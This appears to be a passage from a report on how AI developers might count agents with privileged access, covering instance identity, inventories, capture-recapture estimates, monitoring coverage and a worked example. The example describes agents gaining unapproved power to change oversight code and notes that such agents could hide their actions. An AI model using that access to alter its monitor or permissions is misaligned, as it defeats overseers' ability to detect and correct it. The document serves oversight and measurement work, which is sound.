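Restarts don't affect a snapshot, but they can greatly change a cumulative total. Carlini's experiment would count as 16 if the total is of agents, or nearly 2,000 if it is of sessions.

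KunYuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoulAuth* that a long-lived AI system should keep its identity when its credentials, sessions or running software change. Past events should also stay attached to the identity they had when they happened, even if the records later change. Their own software only partly meets these requirements. They add that a computation that exists for a single request may not need its own identity if the application that made the request takes responsibility for it.

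That exception is reasonable for deciding who is accountable, but it would be a mistake in an access count. A sub-agent that can merge code can do so in very little time, even if it is recorded under its parent's name.

The best test for counting is probably whether the agent's history and task continue after the interruption, with only one copy running. Huang and colleagues use a similar rule for long-lived agents.

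| What happens | How to count it |
|---|---|
| A machine fails and the platform restores the agent's history on another | Same instance, second run |
| The platform moves an agent to another cluster | Same instance |
| An agent receives a new token or account | Same instance |
| A researcher starts the same set-up with no history | New instance |
| The platform restores one saved history twice and both copies run | One continuing instance and one new one |

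The platform can apply these rules by storing the instance number with the agent's saved history, so that the two move together. A SPIFFE identity also survives a restart or a move, as long as the new process matches the registered conditions, but only because it identifies the workload rather than the individual copy. If one of 300 copies stops and another takes its place, their shared identity does not show the change.

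### Linking a sub-agent to its parent

Several existing records don't reliably link a sub-agent to its parent. The "parent ID" field in a SPIRE registration normally identifies the helper program on the machine, not the parent agent. If an agent runs its sub-agents inside its own process, SPIRE detects only one process. A token can carry a unique number that lets an auditor trace it back to when it was issued, but this links a request to a credential, not one agent to another. Nested "act" fields can name both agents, but only if each agent obtains its token through an exchange that records them.

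*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes an auditable chain from source data to final action, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. This would help an investigator follow a decision, but it would not be enough to count agents, because an agent can hand work to another that is already running.

A count needs a *start record*, which the platform writes whenever it starts or restores an agent. The record should include the new instance's number, the number of the agent that asked for it, the principal, the set-up and the time. When the agent stops, the platform should add the stop time to the record.

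| Instance | Run | Parent | Started | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | None (Maria started it) | 09:00 | 11:00 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 10:00 | 10:06 |
| 4 | 2 | None (restored) | 11:30 | 15:00 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 14:00 | 14:24 |

These four lines are enough to calculate every measure. Three instances started and used six agent-hours across four runs. The peak was two agents at once. A snapshot would show no agents at 11:15 and one at noon.

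The platform has to record the parent's number when a sub-agent starts, because the parent may finish first. Stop times are harder to collect, since an agent whose machine fails cannot report that it has stopped. Suppose 1% of the 2,000 sub-agents an hour end this way. If the platform lists them as running until somebody notices, 480 of them will build up in a day, more than twice the 200 actually running. If it requires each agent to report regularly, and treats any that has been silent for twenty minutes as stopped, the list will include about seven stopped agents at a time.

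## Identity sprawl and agents missing from the inventory

A platform can write start records only for the agents it starts. To find the rest, a developer has to check its inventory of known accounts and agents, and then search for agents missing from it.

### What sprawl does to a count

*Identity sprawl* is the build-up of more accounts, keys and other identities than an organisation can track. Among non-human identities it has four main parts, some of which raise a count of running agents while others lower it.

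| Part of the sprawl | Typical case | Effect on a count of running agents |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | One agent has several identities | Too high |
| Dormant accounts | An agent stopped months ago but its account remains | Too high |
| Accounts with no owner | The engineer who set up the agent has left | Too high if the agent has stopped, too low if somebody wrongly strikes it off |
| Unregistered agents | Somebody started an agent without adding it to the inventory | Too low |

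Duplicates sometimes come from the system that does the counting. In Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025), organisations had up to 67 times as many users on Microsoft's Azure cloud as on Amazon's or Google's. Sysdig, a cloud security company, traced the difference to Azure adding a user each time somebody signed in to another application through Microsoft's directory. According to Sysdig, an employee with six Office applications counted as seven users.

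Dormant accounts are also common. Veza (2025), which sells identity security software, analysed permission records from large companies and classed 38% of accounts as dormant. It also found 824,000 accounts, or 8% of the total, that still had access but had no owner in the companies' staff records. A dormant account belongs in a count of granted access, because anyone with its credential can still use it, but it is not a running agent.

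Overcounting and undercounting can hide each other. Suppose an inventory lists 1,000 agents, but 100 are duplicates and 200 have stopped, so only 700 are running. If staff are also running 300 agents that they never registered, the total of 1,000 is correct. When the security team deletes the 300 bad entries, the inventory becomes much more useful, but its total is now 30% too low, and anyone who follows the published figure will think the developer has cut back on agents.

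### Published ratios of machine to human identities

Security companies often express sprawl as the ratio of machine identities to human ones. "Machine identity" usually means much the same as "non-human identity". Published ratios range from about ten to well over a hundred machine identities per human identity.

The lowest ratios of workload to human identities come from Microsoft. Its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* gives a ratio of 10 to 1, based on more than 500 risk assessments. Its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* repeats that figure, but the report's own totals of 174.3 million workload identities and 34.5 million human identities give a ratio of about 5 to 1. Microsoft does not explain the difference.

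The 10 may be an average of each organisation's ratio, and small companies can pull that average up sharply. Microsoft puts small and medium-sized businesses at 50 to 1. If one company has 1,000 people and 2,000 machine identities, and another has 10 people and 500, their ratios are 2 and 50, which average 26. But the two companies together have about 2.5 machine identities per person.

The highest ratio, 144 to 1, comes from customers of Entro, which sells software for managing non-human identities. Cabra (2025) reports it in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure*. Two surveys by the research firm Vanson Bourne produced figures between these extremes. CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025) reports more than 80 to 1 from a survey of 2,600 security decision-makers, and Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape*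 (2026) reports 109 to 1 from a survey of 2,930.

| Source | Machine identities per human | What it counted | Where the data came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | 10 | Virtual machines, apps, services, containers and scripts | More than 500 risk assessments |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 10 stated, 5 from its totals | Identities assigned to apps, containers and other software | Customers of its permissions product |
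| Veza, 2025 | 17 | Workloads, service accounts, keys, bots, tokens and certificates | Its own analysis of large companies |
| Sysdig, 2025 | 45, or 35 after filtering | Service accounts in the cloud | Its own usage data |
| CyberArk, 2025 | More than 80 | Machine identities, from respondents' answers | Survey of organisations with at least 500 employees |
| Palo Alto Networks, 2026 | 109 | Service accounts, secrets, certificates, tokens, workload identities and AI agents | Survey in March and April 2026, including smaller companies |
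| Cabra, 2025 | 144 | 27 million non-human identities | Entro's customers |

All six companies sell security software, and each produced or commissioned its own figure, so they all gain if the problem looks large. That shared incentive is a reason to distrust the general level of the numbers, but it doesn't explain why they differ by a factor of almost thirty.

Different definitions of a machine identity probably explain most of the range in the ratios. A single company with 1,000 employees could produce nearly the whole range without changing its software. If it counts only the 5,000 service accounts in use, its ratio is 5 to 1. Counting 5,000 dormant accounts as well makes it 10 to 1, adding 30,000 keys and certificates to the count makes it 40 to 1, and adding 100,000 tokens valid on the day of the count makes it 140 to 1.

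The count of humans is no more stable. Nearly 15% of the organisations in Sysdig's data had no human accounts connected to their cloud because staff signed in through a separate service, so their ratio would be infinite. Entro's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) gives the previous year's ratio as 92 to 1, so the ratio rose by 56%. But Cabra puts the growth in non-human identities at only 44%, so the number of humans in the data must have fallen by about 8%. Perhaps the companies cut staff, or Entro gained customers of a different kind. Palo Alto Networks' respondents expected human identities to grow by 56% in twelve months. Few companies will hire that fast, so respondents were either guessing or counting accounts instead of people.

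Averages can also be misleading. The organisations in Sysdig's data had an average of 915 users and 41,605 service accounts, or about 45 service accounts per user. A Sysdig press release (2025) instead gave a ratio of 40,000 to 1, apparently by subtracting one average from the other rather than dividing. The averages also depended heavily on a few extreme cases, including an organisation with more than 1.6 million unassigned service accounts. When Sysdig removed the most extreme 11% of organisations, the average number of service accounts fell to 5,330.

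The Palo Alto Networks figure is the only one in the table that counts AI agents separately, at 79 of the 109 machine identities per human. It is hard to believe that companies have 79 working agents per human. OpenAI's research staff, who use agents far more than most people do, averaged about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. The figure also leaves only 30 other machine identities per human, whereas CyberArk's survey a year earlier found more than 80 in total. Companies are unlikely to have removed so many ordinary service accounts in a year. More likely, respondents now apply the word "agent" to software they previously called something else, though the change in the sample may also have contributed.

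It can be difficult to find out what a ratio measured once other sources repeat it. BeyondTrust's *How Non-Human Identities and Agentic AI Are Redefining the Rules*, a marketing article, attributes a ratio of 45 to 1 to the research firm Gartner but doesn't name a report, so readers can't check from the article what Gartner counted.

An AI developer therefore shouldn't estimate how many agents it has by multiplying its headcount by a published ratio. Even an accurate ratio would reveal little about privileged access, because a few identities may hold most of it. Veza found that 0.01% of non-human identities, or ten in every 100,000, controlled 80% of cloud permissions.

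The inventory may also define privilege in a way that excludes software. When Palo Alto Networks asked respondents which statement best matched their organisation's definition of a "privileged identity", 84% chose one that covers only people, such as IT administrators or developers with sensitive access. Only 15% chose the one about machine identities. In most of these organisations, a list of privileged identities based on that definition would leave out AI agents, however much access they had.

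### A survey by a training organisation

*2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) comes from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff and is less dependent on selling identity software. The survey had sponsors, but Greene (2026), in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*, states that they had no part in designing it or in collecting or analysing the data. More than 500 security professionals took part, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* (2026). About 85% of respondents were in the United States, and the largest group worked in organisations with 100 to 1,000 employees.

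In the survey, 76% of organisations reported growth in their non-human identities. That figure is the share of organisations that saw any growth, not the amount by which the identities grew, so Infosecurity Magazine's headline is wrong to describe it as a 76% increase.

How often organisations replace, or rotate, these identities' credentials affects a count because a credential that nobody replaces can keep working for years after its agent has stopped. In the survey, only 8% of organisations rotate more than three-quarters of these credentials every 90 days, 59% rotate fewer than half, and 15% don't know. SANS reports that 92% fail to rotate most of them, but this overstates the result because the 92% appears to include about 18% who rotate between half and three-quarters.

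The "don't know" answers are better evidence about inventories. An organisation that cannot state its rotation rate probably has no complete list of credentials to calculate it from. Another 5% of respondents did not know whether their organisation ran agentic AI. About 73% were deploying "agentic AI or automations" that need credentials, but that phrase includes ordinary scripts, so the share with AI agents could be much lower.

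None of this describes AI developers directly. They know that they run agents, and the large ones have far more than 1,000 employees. But their staff also start agents faster than anyone can add them to a register by hand.

### Three places to look for agents

Granot (2026), in *Your AI Agent Inventory Is Wrong. Here's How to Fix It*, asserts that the number of agents security leaders report is almost always wrong by a factor of about ten. Granot offers no data for this claim and works for Astrix, which sells software that finds agents. The article is more useful on where to look for agents. Astrix combines lists from the platforms where staff officially set up agents, traces in the systems that handle sign-ins and permissions, and reports from security software on employees' machines.

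| Place | What it shows | What it misses | What it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Agents that somebody set up on an official platform or added by hand | Agents that nobody registered | Agents that have stopped |
| Access logs | Identities that asked for access during the period | Agents that made no request, and agents that worked under a person's login | Ordinary scripts that look like agents |
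| Software on employees' machines | Agent programs installed or running there | Agents on servers or in another company's cloud | Programs that somebody installed but never used |

AI developers have an advantage over other companies in finding unregistered agents because they run the models themselves. Every agent built on a developer's own model has to send requests to the developer's model servers, even if the agent runs on a laptop, so the server logs are a good place to look. The logs don't cover agents built on other companies' models, and a request may not show whether it came from an agent or a person.

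Combining the lists is harder than collecting them. The agent on Maria's laptop might appear in the registry as "coding-agent", in the repository's log as "maria" and in the laptop report as a process number. Without a shared identifier, an analyst searching for missing agents could easily count this one three times. The instance labels described earlier would solve this for agents that have them.

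### Estimating how many agents no list shows

Even a well-matched combination of lists leaves out the agents that are on none of them. Biologists use a method called *capture-recapture* for a similar problem, counting the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, they probably marked about a quarter of all the fish. Epidemiologists use the method on overlapping lists of patients, and it works the same way on lists of agents.

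Suppose a developer wants to know how many configured agents its staff are using. Its registry lists 300 agents. Its access logs show 240, of which 180 (75%) are also in the registry. If the registry also lists 75% of the agents that the logs missed, then its 300 agents are 75% of the total, so the total is 400.

estimated total = (number in registry × number in logs) ÷ number in both = (300 × 240) ÷ 180 = 400

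| | In the logs | Not in the logs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the registry | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not in the registry | 60 | 40 (estimated) | 100 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

The two lists together contain 360 different agents, so an estimated 40 are on neither. Chance affects which agents end up on which list, so the estimate has a margin of error, which by the usual formula is about 18 agents in either direction at 95% confidence.

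That margin is correct only under four assumptions.

- No agents start or stop between the making of one list and the other.
- Every entry is a real agent of the kind the developer wants to count, listed once.
- Whoever compares the lists can tell when two entries refer to the same agent.
- Agents on one list are no more or less likely than others to be on the other list.

Because of the first assumption, the example counts configured agents and not short-lived instances, few of which would still be running when the second list was made.

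### Why the estimate will probably be too low

Unregistered agents are likely to break the last assumption. When an engineer starts an agent on the official platform, the platform may add it to the registry, give it an identity and log its requests in one step. An agent set up on a laptop may get none of these. Agents in the registry are then more likely than others to appear in the logs, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance. The extra overlap makes both lists look more complete than they are, so the estimate is too low.

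The effect can be large. Suppose the developer really has 500 agents, half on the platform and half on laptops.

| | Actual number | In the registry | In the logs | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 250 | 225 | 180 | 162 |
| Laptops | 250 | 75 | 60 | 18 |
| Total | 500 | 300 | 240 | 180 |

The bottom row has the same 300, 240 and 180 as before, so the estimate is still 400. But 140 agents are on neither list, rather than the 40 that the estimate implies. The calculated margin of 18 does not reflect this error of 100 because it allows only for chance.

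If the analyst knows which of the listed agents run on laptops, they can correct this by estimating each group separately. That gives (225 × 180) ÷ 162 = 250 for the platform and (75 × 60) ÷ 18 = 250 for the laptops, which add up to the correct 500. In practice, some laptop agents will be easier to find than others, so the separate estimates will still tend to be low.

A third list can reveal the problem even if the analyst has not thought of the right groups. Suppose a search of employees' machines finds 100 agents, of which 30 are in the registry. The comparison with the logs suggested that the registry covers 75% of agents, so it should have included about 75 of the 100. The discrepancy means that the registry covers some kinds of agent much better than others, so the figure of 400 is unreliable.

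No calculation can estimate the number of agents that have no chance of appearing on any of the lists. Another 100 such agents at the developer would not change any number in the tables of listed agents.

Poor records, by contrast, tend to raise the estimate. If 60 of the 300 registry entries are for agents that stopped long ago, the estimate should be (240 × 240) ÷ 180 = 320, not 400. The estimate also rises, from 400 to 480, if the analyst fails to match 30 of the 180 agents on both lists because their names differ.

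These errors could offset the effect of unregistered agents, but there is no reason to expect them to do so exactly. A developer should therefore remove dormant entries and match the names carefully before calculating anything. The result will then probably be too low, so the developer should report it as "at least 400".

### Coverage and its denominator

Coverage is the share of all agents, or of all agent activity, that a counting method captures. Calculating it requires a total as the denominator. The example registry of 300 agents has three different coverage figures.

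| Denominator | Total | Coverage of the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on either list | 360 | 83% |
| Agents estimated by capture-recapture | 400 | 75% |
| Agents that really exist | 500 | 60% |

The first figure is the easiest to calculate, and it makes the developer look best because it leaves out every agent that is on neither list. If a developer compared the registry only with itself, the figure would be 100%.

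Coverage can also be measured as a share of something other than agents. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic, but the share of traffic monitored can differ considerably from the share of agents monitored. Suppose a developer has 400 agents and monitors 360 of them. If those 360 make 1,000 requests a day each and the other 40 make nine each, the developer monitors 360,000 of 360,360 requests, or 99.9% of the traffic, but only 90% of the agents.

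Traffic is a reasonable denominator for judging how much of the agents' work a monitor covers, but the number of agents with privileged access is more relevant for a count of privileged agents. If ten of the 400 agents can copy model weights, and four of those ten are among the 40 that the monitor misses, the monitor covers 60% of the agents that matter most.

A developer can also measure coverage directly by starting some harmless test agents, in the same ways staff usually start theirs, and checking how many appear in the inventory. If 40 out of 50 appear, coverage is about 80%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the test agents resemble real ones. If a security team starts all 50 on the official platform, for example, the test won't show how well the inventory covers agents running on laptops.

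Every published count needs a coverage figure because coverage usually changes over time. Suppose a developer counts 300 agents in January with 60% coverage, and 440 in July with 80%. The count has risen by 47%, but the total number of agents has risen by only about 10%, from 500 to 550. Most of the increase in the count comes from agents that were already running in January but that the developer had not yet found.

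## Counting conventions tested on one developer

Better coverage, new accounts, shorter-lived tokens and split tasks can all raise a count while the agents stay the same. One way to compare counting methods is to apply them all to the same developer, change one thing at a time, and check which counts change.

### What a convention has to state

A counting convention needs seven rules. The right-hand column gives the ones for the invented developer in this section.

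| Part | What it settles | Rule in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What counts as one | Depends on the measure, and its definition says which |
| Systems in scope | Which systems count as protected | Training code, training cluster, stored model weights, oversight code |
| Level of access | How much power qualifies an agent | Effective access that needs no person's approval |
| Time basis | A moment, a peak or a total | Peaks and totals over 30 days |
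| Duplicates | What to do when one agent appears twice | An agent instance counts once, however many accounts, tokens or systems it uses |
| Coverage | What share of agents the method finds | 100%, which is possible only because the developer is invented |
| Restatement | What happens to old figures when a rule changes | Recalculate them from stored records, or mark the break |

Official counts of computers already have rules like these. The *FY 2025 CIO FISMA Metrics* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists the questions that federal agencies must answer about their own security under a law called FISMA. Each agency states how many devices it has, and an automated monitoring programme supplies a second figure for the devices it discovered. The second figure is an average over a set number of days, such as 45, so that one unusual day has little effect. Devices that the programme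 cannot classify are listed separately as "unknown" until somebody identifies them. The metrics also sort systems into classes that do not overlap, and the class counts must not add up to more than the total.

Most of this would suit agents. For example, an agent whose access nobody has worked out should be counted as "unknown", not as having no access. But CISA also removes zeros from the device data before averaging, to keep the figure stable. A zero for an agency's computers is almost certainly a data error, but a count of agents should keep its zeros, because a day when no agent could copy the model weights may be what a developer wants.

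### Six ways to count

Let *N*(*t*) be the number of agent instances running at time *t* that can change or copy at least one protected system without a person's approval. The six candidates follow.

1. *Live credentials*: the highest number of valid credentials, at any moment in the period, that agents could use for privileged access.
2. *Registered agent identities*: the highest number of identities in the developer's directory, at any moment in the period, that belong to agents and carry privileged access.
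3. *Peak simultaneous instances*: the largest value of *N*(*t*) in the period.
4. *Agent-hours with privileged access*: the average of *N*(*t*) multiplied by the number of hours in the period.
5. *Role-and-system pairs*: the number of pairs (*r*, *s*) in which agents with role *r* can change or copy protected system *s* without a person approving the action. A role here is a configured agent, such as "coding agent".
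6. *Agents' share of privileged changes*: changes by agents ÷ (changes by agents + changes by people). A change belongs to whoever wrote or started it, even if somebody else approved it, and copying the weights counts as a change.

The pairs come from the permission lists that Chan and colleagues propose as Metric #14. If a developer keeps such a list by role, it only has to count the entries marked "no approval".

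Peak instances and agent-hours resemble two measures that governments use for research staff: headcount and full-time equivalents. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), an international guide to research statistics, calls for both because counting only people whose main job is research would leave out a lot of work, while counting everyone who does any research would exaggerate the amount. A professor who spends 30% of the year on research adds 1 to the headcount and 0.3 to the full-time equivalents.

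Two of the manual's rules would work badly for agents. Its preferred headcount is taken on a fixed date, because a total over the year can easily count people twice, but a fixed date would miss agents that run in bursts. It also recommends leaving out people who spend less than a tenth of their time on research, but an agent needs far less time than that to copy model weights. One of the manual's consistency checks also works for agents. Full-time equivalents can never exceed the headcount, and likewise the average number of agents running (agent-hours divided by hours) can never exceed the peak. If a developer's figures break this rule, its records contain an error.

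### The developer before any changes

At any moment, the developer has 100 agents with privileged access running in three roles. Agents in an "open" role can change or copy the system without approval.

| Role | Running at once | Training code | Training cluster | Stored weights | Oversight code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 80 | Open | Open, because a pipeline installs merged code | No access | With approval |
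| Job agent | 18 | No access | Open | No access | No access |
| Storage agent | 2 | No access | No access | Open | No access |

Forty engineers each run two coding agents under their own logins, using access keys saved on their laptops. Each coding agent runs for six hours, and another starts as soon as it finishes. The job and storage agents run all month, each with its own identity and a token that lasts 24 hours.

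Two simplifications keep the example small: code on the cluster cannot read the stored weights, and "oversight code" means the monitor and the safety tests but not the file that sets permissions. An engineer must touch a physical security key to approve a change, so agents cannot approve their own changes.

In 30 days, agents make 8,000 changes to the protected systems and people make 2,000. The coding agents make 6,000 of the agents' changes, including 150 to oversight code. An engineer approves each of those 150.

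### Four changes

The developer then makes four changes, 30 days apart, and each stays in place.

1. The coding agents move from engineers' logins to their own identities. Each running copy gets one, with the same access as before, and loses it when it stops.
2. The lifetime of tokens falls from 24 hours to one hour.
3. One job agent has been spending the whole month (720 hours) re-running old experiments. The developer splits this work among 20 sub-agents that run at the same time for 36 hours each, which is still 720 hours in total.
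4. The developer drops the approval requirement for the coding agents' changes to oversight code.

The first three changes leave the agents able to do about the same things as before. The fourth gives 80 of them unsupervised control over the software meant to catch their mistakes. A good measure should therefore stay level through the first three changes and rise with the fourth.

| Measure | Start | 1. Own identities | 2. Shorter tokens | 3. Task split | 4. Approval dropped |
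|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live credentials | 60 | 340 | 100 | 119 | 119 |
| Registered agent identities | 20 | 100 | 100 | 119 | 119 |
| Peak simultaneous instances | 100 | 100 | 100 | 119 | 119 |
| Agent-hours with privileged access | 72,000 | 72,000 | 72,000 | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| Role-and-system pairs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agents' share of privileged changes | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

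Of the six measures, only the count of role-and-system pairs changes as it should. The other five do not change when the agents gain control of the monitor.

Staying level in the first three tests is weak evidence that a count measures access, because any fixed number would also stay level. The fourth test distinguishes a measure of access from a number that is merely stable.

### Why the numbers moved or stayed level

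**Live credentials.** At the start, agents can use 40 saved keys and 20 tokens. After the first change, every new coding agent gets a 24-hour token but runs for only six hours, so its token stays valid for another 18. This leaves four valid tokens for each running coding agent, or 320, plus 20 for the other agents, for a total of 340. One-hour tokens remove the ones left over from finished agents, and the total drops to 100.

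A developer that counted the tokens it *issued* would record a sevenfold rise after the second change, from 340 a day to 2,400, in the same month that the number of live tokens fell by 71%.

**Registered identities.** The first change adds 80 identities for agents that were already running. The third adds 19 more because 20 sub-agents replace one agent. If the developer followed Microsoft's advice and registered one identity per set-up, the figures would be 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The count would then no longer rise after the third change, but it would still rise after the first and fail to reflect the fourth.

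The count of **peak instances** stays the same through the first two changes only because the developer counts labelled instances, not accounts. It then rises by 19 when the task is split among sub-agents. After they finish, a snapshot taken during the rest of that month would show 99 agents, one fewer than before.

The rise partly reflects a real increase in speed. After the third change, the agents have the same permissions but work faster. If the sub-agents share a fault, they can do a month's worth of damage in a day and a half, and people have much less time to notice. Whether the peak passes this test depends on whether the reader cares about speed, and somebody responsible for stopping a faulty agent probably should.

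The total number of **agent-hours** stays at 72,000 throughout, so it doesn't reflect speed or stakes. One agent working for 30 days adds as many agent-hours as 20 agents working for 36 hours. The two storage agents can copy the company's most valuable files, but they contribute 1,440 agent-hours, or 2% of the total. The total also doesn't show that, after the fourth change, 57,600 of the agent-hours come with power over the monitor.

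The amount of work done in an agent-hour also varies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine agents worked in parallel on a safety research problem for 800 cumulative hours. They recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. The counts of nine agents and 800 agent-hours are both accurate, but a reader couldn't use either to predict that result.

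**Role-and-system pairs.** Four pairs are open at the start: the coding agent with the training code, the coding agent with the cluster, the job agent with the cluster, and the storage agent with the weights. The count doesn't depend on accounts, tokens or numbers of copies, so the first three changes don't affect it. The fourth change opens a fifth pair, the coding agent with the oversight code. If the oversight code also included the file that sets permissions, the coding agent could give itself access to the weights too, which would bring the count to six.

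Like the permission lists they come from, the pairs leave out scale. The developer would report five pairs whether it ran 80 coding agents or 8,000. The number of pairs also depends on how finely the roles are divided. If three teams each had their own version of the coding agent, with identical access, the original four pairs would become eight. The convention should therefore count roles with identical access as one.

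**Agents' share of changes.** The share stays at 80% when the coding agents get their own identities only because the logs label agents' sessions. Without those labels, the coding agents' 6,000 changes would appear under engineers' names until the switch, and the share would then jump from 20% to 80%.

It misses the fourth change because agents were already writing those 150 changes, and only the human approval was removed. Counting only the changes that no person approved helps a little, but changes to oversight code are so rare that the share rises only from 78.5% to 80%, which is easy to miss. The effect is obvious only if the developer reports each system separately. Oversight code had 200 changes in the month, and the share that agents made without a person's approval rises from 0% to 75%.

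Shares like this also depend heavily on what counts as an agent's change, as published figures for AI-written code show. Anthropic's chief executive said AI was writing 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an outside analysis, put the company-wide average at the time closer to 50%. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* gives 70–90% for code written "with Claude Code assistance", a phrase that could cover code a person largely wrote. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, lists figures from eleven companies and warns that some refer to new code, some to shipped code and some to AI-assisted work.

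### When the counting rule itself changes

Any convention will need revision, because developers will build new systems and new kinds of agent. Chan and colleagues expect their own metrics to need revision too. Keeping the old figures useful after a revision will be difficult.

OECD's *Data and Metadata Reporting and Presentation Handbook* (2007) separates jumps in a series caused by a change in measurement, such as a new definition or a wider survey, from those caused by a change in the world, such as a new tax or a war. It calls only the first kind a "series break". In the example, the jump in registered identities after the first change is a series break, because it came from an administrative change at the source of the data. The extra role-and-system pair after the fourth change reflects a change in the world.

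The handbook's rules for handling a break are simple enough to apply to agents:

- Avoid changing definitions without good reason, but don't keep an outdated one that no longer matches reality.
- Warn readers well in advance, and explain the reason.
- Produce the figures under both the old and the new rule for a time, so that the size of the break is known.
- Mark the break in every table, and do not join the line across it in a graph.
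- State the cause of the break, the exact difference between the two rules and, where possible, the size of the effect.
- Recalculate the old figures under the new rule as far back as the data allow, ideally two or three years.

If the example developer switches from publishing registered identities to publishing peak instances just before the first change, it should publish both figures for that month, 20 and 100. Readers can then tell that the fivefold difference comes from the new counting rule.

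The OECD handbook urges caution about multiplying all the earlier figures by five, because the factor is reliable only for the period in which both series exist. If the developer had 10 registered identities a year earlier, multiplying by five would give 50 agents, but the true number may have been 14 if its engineers had barely started using coding agents. Backcasting, which means running a forecasting method in reverse to extend a new series into the past, has a similar weakness when the thing being counted has grown quickly. The European Commission's *Backcasting* recommends choosing a method that keeps the extended series consistent with what was already published. That is good advice for industrial output, but it does not solve the problem for an agent population that barely existed at the time.

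The better method is to recount the individual records. The OECD handbook notes that this takes so much labour that statistical offices may manage it only for their most important series. A developer that keeps a start record for every instance can do it much more easily, because software can recount the records in minutes under any rule that uses the details they contain. The developer would also need old copies of the permissions, since a start record shows which set-up an agent had but not what that set-up could reach at the time. Both cost little to store but can't be recreated later.

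Some breaks in a series happen without anyone deciding on a new rule. The Scottish Government's *Guide to basic quality assurance in statistics* lists a change in how respondents interpret a question as one cause of jumps. A developer that asks its teams how many "agents" they run could get a jump for this reason, as the Palo Alto Networks survey probably did.

### One headline number or several

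There is a good case for publishing a single figure, because few people outside a developer will follow six series, and a number that journalists and legislators can remember is more likely to have consequences. Economists and statisticians have debated this for decades in the case of *composite indicators*, which combine several measures into one index. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives both sides. An index is easier to interpret than a long list of indicators, allows comparisons over time and promotes accountability. It can also invite simplistic conclusions, hide a serious failure in one area behind good results elsewhere, and turn the choice of weights into a political dispute.

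A combined index can hide an increase in access, as the example developer shows. Suppose the index is the average of peak instances, agent-hours and role-and-system pairs, each set to 100 at the start. If the developer halves the number of agents and, in the same month, opens the oversight code to them without approval, the first two components fall to 50, the pairs rise to 125, and the index drops to 75. Anyone who follows the index will conclude that the agents' access has shrunk by a quarter.

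A critic could argue that pairs deserve more weight. With 80% of the weight on pairs and 10% on each of the others, the index rises to 110 on the same facts. So whether the month was good or bad depends on the weights, and the data don't show which weights are right.

A developer can avoid the problem of weights by choosing one plain count as its headline figure. The best candidate is probably the peak number of agents that can change oversight code without a person's approval. In the example this count is 0, 0, 0, 0 and 80, so it behaves correctly in all four tests, and unlike the pairs it grows with the number of agents. However, it would have risen in the third test if the split task had belonged to a coding agent with this access. The count covers oversight code rather than the other systems because agents that can change the monitor may be able to hide what they do everywhere else.

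This headline figure still gives no information about the weights, the cluster or the training code. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that none of their fourteen metrics tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and that the metrics are most useful in combination, where one can make up for another's weaknesses. A headline figure is acceptable if the other figures appear next to it.

### A small panel, with people for comparison

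Four of the six measures are worth keeping: pairs, peak instances, agent-hours and the unapproved share of changes. Live credentials and registered identities are useful to a security team that wants to clean up old access, but they depend too much on the developer's administrative habits to belong in a published series.

The panel also needs a comparison with people, because eighty agents with access to a system may be alarming or unremarkable depending on how many staff have always had the same access. Governments have counted such staff for years. *Privileged Accounts and Users*, a guide to another edition of the US federal metrics, has separate counts for privileged accounts, the users who hold them, shared privileged accounts, and the users assigned to those shared accounts. Separating accounts from users is a good model. But the metrics exclude "non-user accounts", so an agency that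 followed them literally would omit agents with their own service accounts and count an agent using an engineer's login only as that engineer.

After the fourth change, the panel for the example developer would look like this. "People with the same access" means people who can change or copy the system without a second person's approval.

| Protected system | Roles with open access | Peak agents | Agent-hours | People with the same access | Agents' unapproved share of changes |
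|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | 1 | 80 | 57,600 | 40 | 84% |
| Training cluster | 2 | 117 | 70,560 | 45 | 72% |
| Stored weights | 1 | 2 | 1,440 | 3 | 67% |
| Oversight code | 1 | 80 | 57,600 | 0 | 75% |
| All four | 5 pairs | 119 | 72,000 | 48 | 80% |

The bottom row counts each agent and each person once, so the agents, hours and people columns do not add up to the totals there. For example, a coding agent appears in three rows.

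The most important entry is the zero for engineers who can change the monitor alone. No engineer at this developer can do so because the rule requires a second person, but 80 agents now can. Without the column for people, readers could not see that the developer trusts its agents more than its staff with the monitor. The comparison is reassuring for the stored weights, where the counts are two agents and three people.

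There are about 2.5 agents for each person with privileged access. But the agents run day and night, while 48 people working full time put in roughly 8,000 hours in 30 days, so the agents' total hours are about nine times the people's. Neither ratio measures relative influence, because nobody knows how an hour of an agent's work compares with an hour of a person's, and that comparison probably changes with every new model.

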